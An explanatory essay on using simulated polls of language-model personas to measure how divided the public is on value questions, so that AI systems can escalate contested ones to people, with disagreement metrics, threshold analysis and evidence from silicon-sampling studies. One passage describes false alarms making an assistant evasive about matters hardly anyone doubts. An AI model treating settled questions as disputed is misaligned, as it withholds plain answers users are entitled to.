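# Using Language Models to Gauge How Divided the Public Is on a Value Question

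## Why would an AI system need to know how divided people are?

If an AI system could estimate how divided the public is on a question of values, it could answer the questions on which people largely agree and pass the others to people. One possible way to make this estimate is a simulated poll, also called silicon sampling, in which a language model answers an opinion survey in place of human respondents. A language model, the kind of program that chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on, has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. That text contains a great deal of human opinion, so a model can write the answer that a retired farmer or a young city nurse might plausibly give to a survey question. Several hundred such answers together look like a poll result.

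Suppose one user asks an AI assistant whether theft is wrong and another asks whether the law should allow euthanasia. Both questions call for a value judgment, so the assistant can't settle either by looking up a fact. If it answers "yes" to the first in its own voice, almost nobody will be surprised. If it answers "yes" to the second, it takes a side on an issue that divides families, churches and parliaments. Some countries allow euthanasia under certain conditions, while others prosecute it. The two questions differ in their contestedness, meaning how divided a population is on them. Contestedness is different from importance. Whether slavery is wrong is a serious question on which people now hardly disagree, while whether cats are better than dogs divides people but matters very little. Contestedness is also different from difficulty, since people generally agree that theft is wrong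 even though a philosopher may struggle to explain exactly why.

An assistant with millions of users gives much the same opinion on euthanasia to everyone who asks, whereas a friend's opinion is only one of many that a person hears. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, describes a decision about how to respond as more like a policy than an individual choice, because so many people send Claude messages. Anthropic is mainly discussing requests that could do harm, such as questions about household chemicals, but the same reasoning applies to opinions. If the assistant leans one way on euthanasia, it does so in every conversation, including those with people who have not made up their minds. A uniform answer on theft changes little, because nearly everyone who reads it already held that view.

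In conversation, an AI assistant can describe both positions and let the user choose, but a system that acts on someone's behalf often lacks that option. If a hospital has an AI system draft its policy on end-of-life care, the draft must contain some rule about assisted dying. One option in such cases is for the system to escalate the question, which means passing it to a person or a collective procedure, but it then needs some way to tell which questions to escalate.

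### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules on contested topics. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. In the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the assistant should generally answer a question such as whether euthanasia should be legal by presenting laws, social norms and differing cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But it should state clearly that fundamental human rights violations such as genocide and slavery are wrong. OpenAI also wants a straightforward reply to questions with "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective", such as whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

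Theft is not among the examples in this passage. It is not a human rights violation on the scale of genocide, so it presumably falls under the clause about moral ambiguity, but the assistant has to work that out itself. This is easy for theft in general but harder when a parent steals bread for a hungry child. OpenAI also makes a more difficult request, that when a topic has several sides, the assistant give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Level of acceptance is something pollsters measure, and the passage gives neither figures nor a procedure for finding them.

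OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the revisions mainly concern teenage users and, in August, the handling of false premises and the limits of what models can do. Neither summary mentions contested topics, but both mention minor edits without listing them.

Anthropic relies more openly on judgment. It generally prefers cultivating good values in Claude to giving it strict rules, and its instructions on politics reflect that. By default, it wants Claude to provide balanced information, to keep unsolicited political opinions to itself as most professionals who deal with the public do, and to try to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". A separate Anthropic statement on political even-handedness repeats that wording and adds that Claude should be able to describe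 each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support. To do this, a model must know what the sides are, but not how many people are on each.

A commentary in Lawfare describes the constitution's policy on contested questions as "professional reticence", and objects that the document as a whole expresses the outlook of Western, educated, rich and democratic societies. The objection also applies to consensus, because people in one country may have settled a question that people in another still dispute. Anthropic itself notes that what people consider appropriate may vary across regions and cultures. Any claim about whether a consensus exists therefore has to specify the population.

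The two companies' wordings differ in how far a poll can help apply them. A poll can help establish consensus, which is roughly a matter of how many people agree, but deciding whether an opposing view is "valid" requires judging its merits. If a survey found that a third of some population favoured slavery, the question would count as contested there, but OpenAI's rule would still have the assistant call slavery wrong. A measure of contestedness can inform rules of this kind, but it can't replace them.

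Developers put such rules into effect largely through training. A newly built language model only continues text. In a later stage, called instruction tuning, developers train it on examples and ratings of good replies until it follows instructions and gives the kind of answers they prefer. Anthropic, for example, says its constitution plays a crucial role in training. This training includes many examples of what the developer treats as controversial, and the model presumably handles new topics according to how closely they resemble those examples. That resemblance may not match how much people actually disagree. It is also hard for users to check, because they see only a balanced answer or a direct one, with no record of why the model treated the topic as open or settled.

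### A gauge in four steps

A gauge would put an explicit estimate in place of that unstated recognition, or at least beside it. It turns a question into a contestedness score and compares the score with a threshold. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pose the question to a simulated public. The operator usually writes a set of personas, each a short description of a respondent by age, sex, party, religion and so on, and has the model answer once as each of them.
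2. Obtain a distribution of answers, meaning the share of the simulated public that chose each option. (A cheaper variant skips the personas and asks the model directly, in one call, what percentages a population would give.)
3. Compute a score from the distribution, low when the answers pile up on one option and high when they split.
4. Compare the score with a threshold. Below it the system answers by itself, and above it the system escalates.

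In a hypothetical example, 196 of 200 personas call theft wrong and 4 do not. On euthanasia, 110 would allow it, 70 would forbid it and 20 have no opinion. If the score is the share of answers that differ from the most common one, theft scores 2 percent and euthanasia 45 percent. With a threshold of 20 percent, the system answers the question about theft but does not answer the one about euthanasia.

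The 45 percent is useful only if it resembles what living people would have answered, and the operator's choices can change the result, including the mix of personas, the wording of the question and the options offered. Data on public opinion can't determine how much dissent makes a question too divided for a machine to settle, so someone has to choose that threshold, and people may also disagree about where to set it.

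The gauge can miss a dispute by scoring a question that divides people as settled, or raise a false alarm by scoring a question on which people largely agree as contested. OpenAI's examples of bad replies include similar mistakes in conversation. When a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or get one from a breeder, OpenAI faults a reply that presents adoption as the better choice, because people may have valid reasons for going to a breeder. It also faults a reply to a question about tall people in sport that calls the question complex and mentions many differing perspectives.

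When the system misses a dispute, it takes a side and no person reviews the question, so the mistake may go unnoticed for a long time. False alarms, in which the system treats a settled question as disputed, are easy to notice. They take up the time of whoever handles the escalated questions, and in conversation they make an assistant evasive about things that hardly anyone doubts. Lowering the threshold for calling a question disputed catches more disputes but also causes more false alarms.

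Settled questions flagged by mistake can take up much of human reviewers' time when most value questions are settled, as they probably are in everyday use. Suppose a system meets 1,000 value questions, of which 100 divide people, and the gauge classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It flags 90 of the 100 contested questions and, wrongly, 90 of the 900 settled ones. Half of the questions sent to reviewers are therefore settled, and ten contested questions never reach them. Raising the threshold to reduce the reviewers' workload would tend to make the system miss more contested questions.

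### Asking real people instead

The strongest evidence on what a population thinks comes from a new probability-based survey, in which researchers draw respondents at random so that every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Such a survey is expensive and usually takes weeks. Existing polls are cheap to consult but cover only the questions pollsters have already asked. A fixed list of sensitive topics works instantly, but it misses new disputes and flags settled questions along with open ones. For example, a list that includes "euthanasia" would flag the question of whether a doctor may kill a patient who wants to live. A simulated poll can take any question in any wording and give a result within minutes, but no person has answered it.

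OpenAI asked members of the public how its models should behave, and compared their views with the rankings of a model that it had prompted to apply the Model Spec. OpenAI reports that people agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time on average, but cautions that the model's earlier training on human preferences likely influenced how it interpreted the rules. Such an average is a poor measure of how divided people are. It would be 80 percent if one person in five disagreed with the model on every question, but also if everyone agreed with it on three questions in five and half disagreed on the other two.

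A narrow search of preprints found no deployed system or published proposal for a gauge like the one described above, which would poll a simulated public to decide which questions an AI system may answer by itself. One may still exist. The nearest work found was *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025), which concerns quality checks on opinions simulated with large language models (LLMs) for early-stage deliberation. Simulated opinions have a more modest role there, since they can inform a discussion that people go on to have, whereas a gauge would help decide whether people take up the question at all.

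*Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* cites studies of virtual election polls, market research and public opinion about global warming. Much of the evidence on simulated polls comes from work like this, in which researchers wanted to predict a vote, a purchase or a survey result. Success at those tasks only partly carries over to measuring how divided people are. A simulation that reports 95 percent support for a policy when the true figure is 60 percent has correctly identified the winning side, which may be all a forecaster needs. But a measure of division based on that result would show the question as settled, even though two in five people did not support the policy.

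## How is disagreement turned into a number?

The simplest measure of disagreement is the minority share, used in the example of theft and euthanasia. It is the share of people who did not choose the most common answer, or 1 − max(pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share who chose option i. On a yes/no question, it is the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the share who said yes.

Variance is the average squared distance between people's answers and the mean answer. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who answer yes. It runs from 0 when everyone agrees to 0.25 when the public splits evenly. Normalised entropy, a score from information theory, measures how hard it is to guess the answer of a person picked at random. Its formula is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln k, where pᵢ is the share of people who pick option i and k is the number of options. It runs from 0 when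 everyone picks the same option to 1 when all options are equally popular.

On yes/no questions, these scores all rise as the minority grows toward half, so they rank questions in the same order. A 90–10 split, for example, has a minority share of 10 percent, a variance of 0.09 and a normalised entropy of 0.47. An operator who switches from one score to another only has to convert the threshold. With more than two options, the scores can rank questions differently.

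### Three publics on a five-point scale

Suppose a survey asks three groups of 100 people each how far they agree with a statement, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". The first group splits into two opposed camps, and the number of people choosing each answer from 1 to 5 is [50, 0, 0, 0, 50]. The second is close to consensus, at [0, 10, 80, 10, 0], and the third is spread evenly over the scale, at [20, 20, 20, 20, 20].

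The mean answer is 3 in all three publics. In the two camps, everyone is two points from the mean, so the variance is 2², or 4, the highest possible on this scale. In the near-consensus, 20 people in 100 differ from the mean, each by one point, so the variance is 0.2. The even spread has a variance of 2.

Entropy, by contrast, barely separates a public in two opposed camps from one that mostly agrees. The two camps score ln 2 / ln 5, or 0.43, the near-consensus scores 0.40 and the even spread scores 1. This is because entropy ignores the order of the options, as Ruedin (2023) mentions in passing in *An Introduction to the R Package Agrmt*, a guide to software for such scores. If the 50 people who strongly agree all moved to "disagree", next to their opponents at "strongly disagree", the entropy would still be 0.43, while the variance would fall from 4 to 0.25.

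With an entropy threshold of 0.5, the system would escalate the evenly spread question but would itself answer the one on which the public has split into two camps. Minority share has a similar defect, since it is 80 percent for the even spread and 50 percent for the two camps. Both scores still make sense when the options have no order, as in a choice among five charities, where variance has no meaning.

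Variance has a weakness too, because it treats the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" as equal to the step from "disagree" to "neutral", and nobody knows whether respondents see it that way. Ruedin notes that several researchers have questioned using standard deviations (the square root of variance) for this kind of ordered-scale data. Van Der Eijk (2001), in *Measuring Agreement in Ordered Rating Scales*, proposed an alternative called agreement, or A, which cuts the distribution into horizontal layers and scores each one. The documentation on R-Forge, a site that hosts statistical software, gives each layer's score as 1 − (S − 1)/(K − 1), where S is the number of positions the layer fills and K is the number of positions on the scale.

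The near-consensus has two layers. The bottom layer holds 10 people at each of positions 2, 3 and 4, so it scores 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. The remaining 70 people are all at position 3 and form the second layer, which scores 1. Weighting each layer by its share of the people gives 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.85.

A layer with a gap in it needs a correction, because people on either side of an empty position agree less than neighbours do. The software examines every set of three positions, taken in order from left to right. Let G be the number of sets in which an empty position lies between two filled ones, and N the number in which an empty position comes before or after two filled ones. The software then multiplies the layer's score by [(K − 2)N − (K − 1)G] / [(K − 2)(N + G)]. For the two camps, N is 0 and G is 3, so the correction is −4/3. Multiplying the uncorrected score of 3/4 by this gives an agreement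 of −1, the lowest possible value. A value of 0 means an even spread, and 1 means complete agreement. The measure A needs at least three options, so it doesn't work for yes/no questions.

Economists developed another measure of how a society divides into hostile groups. *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization* (2025) traces it to a 1994 article by Esteban and Ray.

*Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization* describes a model in which antagonism depends on how alienated people feel from other groups and how strongly they identify with their own. The formula adds up πᵢ^(1+α) πⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ| over all pairs of groups, where πᵢ is a group's share of the population and yᵢ is its position. The distance |yᵢ − yⱼ| represents alienation, and the exponent α represents identification. Raising α gives more weight to large groups that share one position.

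At α = 0, the formula gives the average distance between two people picked at random, which is 2 for the two camps and 1.6 for the even spread. At α = 1, the two camps score 1 and the even spread scores 0.32, because nobody in the even spread belongs to a large bloc.

| Answers | Minority share | Variance | Normalised entropy | Agreement A | Esteban–Ray (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps [50, 0, 0, 0, 50] | 50% | 4 | 0.43 | −1 | 1.00 |
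| Near-consensus [0, 10, 80, 10, 0] | 20% | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Even spread [20, 20, 20, 20, 20] | 80% | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.32 |

Variance, agreement and the Esteban–Ray measure all rank the two camps as the most divided and the near-consensus as the least. Variance is probably good enough for ordered answers, and it is easy to compute. It is also the basis of variance correlation, which compares a model's predicted disagreement with people's actual disagreement across many questions.

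### Gaps between groups

None of the scores in the table depends on who gave which answer. A pollster who knows the respondents' party or religion can also compute the gap between two groups' mean answers, |m₁ − m₂|. In the public with two camps, the gap between two equally large parties is 4 if all supporters of one party answer 1 and all supporters of the other answer 5, and 0 if each party's supporters split evenly between 1 and 5. The variance is 4 in both cases.

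DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996), in *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, treated both the spread of opinion as a whole and differences between social groups as forms of polarization. The two can change separately. Baldassarri and Gelman (2011), in *Partisans Without Constraint*, noted that Americans' attitudes on individual issues had become no more variable over two or three decades, while the electorate seemed to have become more partisan. A measure based on variance alone would have missed that change.

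The gap also matters when the groups are countries. If everyone in one country answers 1 and everyone in another answers 5, the variance within each country is 0, and the gauge scores the question as settled in both. Pooling the answers shows the disagreement only if both countries carry enough weight. Suppose everyone in a small country with 1 percent of the pooled population answers no to a question, and everyone else answers yes. The minority share is then 1 percent, lower than the 2 percent for theft in the earlier example. An assistant that serves many countries would need a score for each country and a measure of the gaps between them.

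### What the answers leave out

Two questions can each split the public in half even if people care passionately about one and hardly at all about the other. A scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" captures some of this intensity, but it mixes how strongly people hold a view with how extreme the view is. Pollsters can ask about intensity separately, as Cobb and Nance (2011) did in *The Consequences of Measuring Non-Attitudes about Foreign Trade Preferences*. They surveyed 663 adults in North Carolina and found that opponents of trade agreements held their view more intensely than supporters did.

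The operator must also decide how to treat personas with no opinion. In the hypothetical euthanasia poll, counting the 20 such personas as dissenters gives a minority share of 45 percent, and leaving them out gives 39 percent. With a threshold of 40 percent, this decision alone would determine whether the system escalated the question.

People who answer a question may have had no opinion on it before they were asked. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes, and the classic evidence for them comes from the United States in the late 1950s. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Converse analysed a study that asked the same people the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

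Converse explained the pattern with a simple model in which some people hold a perfectly stable opinion and everyone else answers at random. The model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power, and fitted the others somewhat less well. He also considered whether badly written questions might explain the instability, but people who had shown concern about an issue unprompted gave much more stable answers to the same questions.

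Under the model, random answers can make the public look divided even when everyone with a real opinion agrees. If a share s of the public has a stable opinion and everyone else flips a coin each time, then s + (1 − s)/2 of the public will take the same side twice. Setting this equal to 13/20 gives s = 0.3, so 70 percent of the answers would be random. If the 30 percent with a real opinion all agreed, the poll would still come out at about 65 to 35, and a gauge with a threshold of 20 percent would wrongly report division.

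Cobb and Nance point out that scholars still debate what unstable answers mean. But respondents also give opinions on things that do not exist. HuffPost describes surveys in which George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati found that 20 to 40 percent of Americans would offer an opinion on fictitious or unknown legislation. In one experiment, 24 percent gave an opinion on an invented "Public Affairs Act of 1975". When the researchers offered the option "haven't thought much about this issue", the figure fell to 4 percent. *Fictitious issues revisited* reports that a significant minority of the British public also evaluated non-existent policy issues, and that people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to do so.

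Telling respondents who supports a policy can create a gap between groups. HuffPost and the polling company YouGov told some respondents that President Obama wanted to repeal the invented act, and 39 percent of Republicans disagreed, compared with 3 percent of Democrats. When they said Republicans in Congress wanted the repeal, 28 percent of Democrats disagreed, compared with 4 percent of Republicans. Among respondents who were told neither, 85 percent chose "unsure" and there was little sign of a partisan divide.

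The same problem can arise with real policies. When Cobb and Nance asked about regional trade agreements, 51 percent of their respondents first said they were neutral. The researchers then pressed those people to choose a side, and a majority of the sample was in favour. Among respondents who thought about trade often or a lot, however, opponents outnumbered supporters by about two to one. The same survey could therefore show a public that was mostly neutral, narrowly in favour or clearly opposed.

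A low score can also hide a dispute about what the words in a question mean. Almost everyone in a country might agree that its government should be democratic but disagree about whether democracy requires proportional representation. Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that disputes over terms such as "democracy" and "work of art" cannot be resolved by argument, yet rest on "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence". Each of these terms refers to a valued achievement with several parts, which people can reasonably rank differently, and what counts as the achievement can change unpredictably with circumstances.

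Gallie illustrated contested concepts with an imaginary sport that has no points or judges, in which the champion is whichever team plays best. At any given time one team has the most supporters, and everyone may acknowledge it as the effective champion. Supporters of the other teams still insist that their own side plays best, and being outnumbered gives them no reason to stop. Contestedness in this sense is a property of a concept, so a gauge of how a population's answers spread does not measure it. Philosophers disagree about whether any concepts fully meet Gallie's conditions, but his example shows why a large majority does not by itself settle a dispute about values.

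### Where to put the threshold

Even a good score leaves open how high it must be before the system escalates. One way to decide is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let q be the probability that a question is contested, given its score. If the system escalates, it risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − q) × F, where F is the cost of one false alarm. If it answers by itself, it risks missing a dispute, with an expected cost of q × M, where M is the cost of one missed dispute. Escalating is cheaper when (1 − q) × F is less than q × M, which means when

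q > F / (F + M).

If missing a dispute is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, the system should escalate any question with more than a 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent, chance of being disputed, even if the question is probably settled. This follows from a standard result about decisions in which some errors are worse than others, for which *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is a common reference.

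In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 value questions are contested. The gauge flags 180 questions, and half of them are contested, so q is 50 percent for a flagged question. Of the 820 it does not flag, 10 are contested, so q is about 1.2 percent. With a threshold of 10 percent, the system should escalate the flagged questions and answer the rest. The 90 false alarms add 90 units of loss and the 10 missed disputes add another 90, for a total of 180. Escalating every question or answering every question would each result in a loss of 900 units.

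If a missed dispute were 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold would fall to 1 percent, and even the questions the gauge did not flag would be above it. Following the gauge would do 90 + 990 = 1,080 units of harm, while escalating everything would still do 900. A gauge that is right nine times out of ten would therefore be worse than no gauge. A developer who considers missed disputes very serious needs a much more accurate gauge, and can't make up for a weak one by adjusting the threshold.

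The threshold in this rule applies to a probability, but a gauge produces a score, such as a variance of 1.3. To convert the score into a probability, the operator needs to take questions that people have already answered and check how often those with a given simulated score divide people. A cutoff taken directly from human surveys would probably be too high, because simulated answers tend to vary less than human ones (variance compression). The operator also has to define "contested" in the human data, for instance as a minority share above 20 percent, because the cost formula doesn't define it. The formula also treats all missed disputes as equally harmful, although a mistake in a hospital's policy on assisted dying would presumably do more harm than one in a conversation about pets.

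### Is division the right trigger?

All of this assumes that a system should defer to people when they are divided. One reason to defer is that an answer half the public rejects may well be wrong. Another is that, even if the answer is right, those who reject it could fairly object to a machine deciding for them. The first reason is weak when most respondents have barely thought about the question. The second applies even when people's reasons are poor, but it concerns their standing to take part in a decision, which does not depend only on how many of them disagree.

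A united majority can wrong a minority. Suppose 96 percent of a town's residents want to ban a form of burial that only the other 4 percent practise. If a question counts as settled when the minority share is below 20 percent, the system could draft the ban. The score is low because few people would bear the harm. A larger or more accurate poll would not help, since the 4 percent figure is correct.

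Division can also come from a factual mistake. Suppose a town splits evenly over closing a bridge because half of the residents wrongly believe that inspectors found cracks in it. The gauge would score the question as highly contested, even though the residents may all want a safe bridge that stays open. The system could help more by reporting what the inspectors found than by passing the question to a panel. A panel would make more sense if residents still disagreed once they knew the facts, perhaps because some would accept more risk than others. A single poll can't show whether a split comes from a factual mistake or from a difference like this.

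Defenders of the gauge can reply that division is only one criterion among several. A system could also escalate any question that touches a basic right or whose burdens fall mainly on a small group, and it could check for factual errors before escalating anything. OpenAI's rule on slavery already limits the role of opinion in a similar way. This reply answers both objections, but it makes the gauge less useful as a replacement for judgment, because someone has to decide which rights are basic and which groups bear the burdens, and people disagree about that too. It also means that a high score can be enough to send a question to people, but a low score can't show that the system may safely answer it alone.

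## How does a simulated poll work, and what has it got right?

Simulated polls usually produce their answers by persona sampling, in which a model answers as one described person after another. The method goes back to *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023), which coined the term "silicon sampling" and tried it on GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 is primitive by current standards, but most later studies have kept the same basic design.

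### One simulated voter at a time

Argyle and colleagues took their voters from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of public opinion in the United States. They turned some of each participant's answers from the 2012, 2016 or 2020 survey into a short first-person description, which they called a backstory. GPT-3 then continued the text.

A backstory for the 2020 election can contain eight details: race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, and whether the person discusses politics with family and friends. A complete prompt of this kind, for an invented respondent, might read:

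> I am a white woman and I am 58 years old. Ideologically, I am slightly conservative, and I think of myself as a Republican. I am somewhat interested in politics, and I sometimes discuss it with my family and friends. I go to church almost every week. In the 2020 presidential election, I voted for

The prompt stops in the middle of a sentence so that the next word will be the answer. A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and the researcher adds up the probabilities of the words that name each candidate. Suppose "Donald" and "Trump" together get 0.60, "Joe" and "Biden" get 0.20, and other words get the rest. Dividing each candidate's probability by the candidates' total of 0.80 gives this persona a 75 percent chance of voting for Trump and a 25 percent chance for Biden. To gauge a value question, an operator would replace the last sentence with something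 like "When a pollster asked me whether the law should allow euthanasia, I answered".

The researcher then pools the personas into one distribution:

p(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ × p(a | bᵢ)

Here bᵢ is a backstory, wᵢ is the share of the population it stands for, and p(a | bᵢ) is the probability of answer a after that backstory. The weights add up to 1.

The weights are needed because people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of any country. Suppose people over 50 make up half of a population but wrote only a fifth of the text a model learned from. Suppose also that 40 percent of them support some policy, compared with 80 percent of younger people. A model that reproduced the mix of its training text would put support at 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 80, or 72 percent. With backstories in the right proportions, it would put support at 60 percent, and the minority who don't support the policy would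 grow from 28 to 40 percent.

Argyle and colleagues point out that this works only if the model has the right answers for each kind of person. If it wrongly put support among the over-50s at 60 percent, the pooled figure would be 70 percent even with perfect weights.

### What GPT-3 got right

Argyle and colleagues called the property that a model needs algorithmic fidelity. They defined it as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in human groups. They proposed four criteria for it:

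1. Readers can't tell the model's answers from human ones (the "Social Science Turing Test").
2. Readers can work out the main facts of the backstory from the answer ("backward continuity").
3. The answer follows naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content ("forward continuity").
4. Ideas, demographics and behaviour go together in the simulated data as they do in human data ("pattern correspondence").

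They set no pass mark for any of these, but asked for repeated support across several data sources, measures and groups. None of the four directly tests whether simulated answers are as spread out as human ones.

Their first study tested whether readers could tell GPT-3's writing from people's. People in an earlier survey had each listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans, and GPT-3 wrote its own lists from those people's backstories. The researchers then hired 2,873 people to judge 7,675 of the lists. The judges thought humans had written 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's, a difference easily explained by chance.

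The vote predictions are the best-known result. The 2022 preprint of *Out of One, Many* compares the Republican share of the two-party vote in the simulation with the share among ANES respondents. In 2012 the simulated share was 39.1 percent and the respondents' share was 40.4 percent. The figures were 43.2 and 47.7 percent in 2016, and 47.2 and 41.2 percent in 2020. The error was largest, at 6 points, in 2020, the only one of the three elections held after OpenAI had trained GPT-3. Simulated and reported votes also correlated at about 0.9 or higher in each year.

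A presidential election, though, is an easy question for a gauge. The two main American parties are always fairly close, so a gauge that labelled every election contested would never be wrong. The backstory also states the voter's party, which in the United States nearly determines how they vote.

In a third study, researchers gave GPT-3 a person's answers to eleven survey questions, written as an interview, and had it answer the twelfth. They compared how strongly pairs of answers were associated in the simulated and human data, and found similar patterns. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* that even this test compared whole groups and did not check whether the model got individual people's answers right.

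A simulation can also reproduce such associations while getting the share of people who choose each answer badly wrong, and a gauge of division depends on those shares. In one comparison in an appendix to the preprint, 52 percent of simulated voters chose "someone else" over the main candidates, while only 8 percent of people did.

### Other ways to obtain a distribution

The original method needs individual survey records, which an operator may not have. Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) showed in *Random Silicon Sampling* that aggregate figures can be enough. For each persona, they drew each of the eight details at random from its overall distribution in the 2020 ANES. Drawing the details separately produces some unlikely people. If 35 percent of a population are Democrats and 30 percent are conservatives, 10.5 percent of the personas will be conservative Democrats, however rare they are in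 reality. They used GPT-3.5, an instruction-tuned successor to GPT-3, which produced 5,441 answers in an hour for 70 cents.

An operator can also choose how to record each persona's answer, and this choice can change the spread completely. Suppose 200 personas each have a 70 percent chance of saying yes. Averaging the probabilities gives a 70 to 30 split. Drawing one answer at random from each persona gives roughly the same split, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3 points. But if the operator records only the most likely answer, all 200 personas say yes and the results show no disagreement. Reading the probabilities is therefore the most efficient option, although they aren't available from some commercial models.

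With few personas, chance can also skew the result. When Sun and colleagues reduced their sample to 108 personas, Trump came out ahead with 51.6 percent, although the full simulation had him well behind. They suggest starting with at least 200. Adding personas reduces this noise but doesn't correct errors in what the model has learned.

To get a described distribution, the operator asks the model to estimate the split directly, without personas. For example, the operator might ask, "Out of 100 adults in Britain, how many would say that the law should allow euthanasia, how many that it should forbid it, and how many that they don't know?" The model replies with three numbers. This lets the model draw directly on any poll results in its training text. But the numbers don't come from a set of simulated people, so the operator has to ask about each group separately to see a gap between groups.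 A model's described distribution also may not match the one it produces through personas.

All these methods use a model as its developer supplied it. Fine-tuning instead trains the model further. The trainer shows it survey questions along with the shares of people who chose each option, and adjusts it so that its answer probabilities move toward those shares. Suh and colleagues did this in 2025 with SubPOP, a collection of survey results for many social groups. Training on these shares suits a gauge of public division better than training on one correct answer per person, but it requires many human answers before the first simulated poll.

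A digital twin is a persona built from what a particular person has already said, such as their earlier survey answers, as in the interview test with GPT-3, or a long conversation. Park and colleagues used two-hour interviews to build the twins in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). A thousand interviews of that length take 2,000 hours of respondents' time, after which an operator can ask the twins any number of new questions.

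### Getting the average right

Many of the successes are in estimating a population's average answer or overall vote share. When Sun and colleagues used random personas, Biden's share of the simulated vote averaged 57.4 percent over ten runs, compared with 58.9 percent in the survey. Matching personas to individual respondents, a less crude method, gave a less accurate estimate in this case, at 55.6 percent.

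On a question with two options, an accurate average also means an accurate spread, because the variance p(1 − p) depends only on the share p. The vote simulations therefore got the overall level of division roughly right, even though they made each party too uniform. Of the simulated Democrats, 99.96 percent voted for Biden, and 99.22 percent of the simulated Republicans voted for Trump, while real party supporters were more divided. These exaggerations largely cancelled out in the total, but they would not on a question where both parties lean the same way.

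On a scale with more options, a simulation can get the average right and still confuse two hostile camps with a near-consensus.

Sun and colleagues also tried ten multiple-choice questions on topics such as climate change, gay marriage and gun regulation. A statistical test found a difference between the simulated and human distributions on every question except income inequality. With more than 5,000 answers on each side, such a test detects even small differences, so the differences it finds are not always serious. But on six of the ten questions, the simulated answers were heavily concentrated on one option.

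One of the six asked whether growing racial and ethnic diversity makes the United States a better place to live, a worse one, or neither. About 90 percent of the personas said better, compared with 54 percent of white respondents and 55 percent of Black respondents in the survey. Close to half of the respondents in those groups did not say better, but a gauge with a 20 percent threshold for the minority share would have scored the question as settled, missing the kind of dispute it is meant to catch.

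Sun and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's training of GPT-3.5 to avoid harmful statements pushed the personas toward inoffensive answers. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its particular errors may not carry over to current models. Still, the same model, personas and survey produced both the good result on the vote and these errors, so success on one question is weak evidence of success on the next.

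### Predicting the effects of experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers might show half of the respondents an argument for a policy and show the others nothing. The difference in support between the two groups is the treatment effect. Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, to simulate 70 experiments that researchers had registered in advance. Ku and colleagues report that the simulated effects had an adjusted correlation of 0.91 with the actual ones, where 1 would be a perfect linear match.

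This is probably the most impressive number in the literature on simulated respondents, and it would be very useful to someone choosing which of several messages to test. But it has little bearing on whether a simulation can gauge how divided the public is. Suppose an argument raises real support for a policy from 46 to 50 percent and simulated support from 92 to 96 percent. The simulation predicts the 4-point effect perfectly, but it shows an almost unanimous public when the real one is evenly split.

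The correlation also doesn't measure whether the simulated effects are the right size. If every simulated effect were exactly twice the true one, the correlation would still be 1. A high correlation shows that the model can predict which interventions have larger effects, but an operator can't use it to determine the level of disagreement.

### Predicting what individuals answer

A simulation that predicted every person's answer correctly would also get the distribution right, but no study comes close to that, and people don't answer consistently enough for any simulation to do so. Converse's respondents in the 1950s often changed sides when interviewers repeated a question.

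Park and colleagues allowed for this by dividing their twins' accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. According to Ku and colleagues, the twins reached 85 percent normalised accuracy on the General Social Survey, a large American survey of attitudes. If people repeat 80 percent of their answers when asked again, for example, a twin that matches 68 percent of their answers scores 68/80, or 85 percent.

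A simulation this accurate can still mismeasure disagreement. Suppose 70 of 100 people say yes to a question and 30 say no, and a simulation gets 85 of them right. If the 15 errors fall almost equally on both sides, the simulated split will be close to 70 to 30. If all 15 turn a no into a yes, the split becomes 85 to 15, and the minority falls below a threshold of 20 percent. Accuracy is 85 percent in both cases because it doesn't measure the direction of the errors, which matters for gauging disagreement.

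*Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) tested four models against a face-to-face national survey of 1,482 people in Chile from August and September 2024. The researchers gave the models each respondent's characteristics and compared the simulated answers with the real ones on 16 questions, for a total of 189,696 simulated profiles. The models did best on trust in institutions. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick each had an accuracy of 0.94 on trust in political parties.

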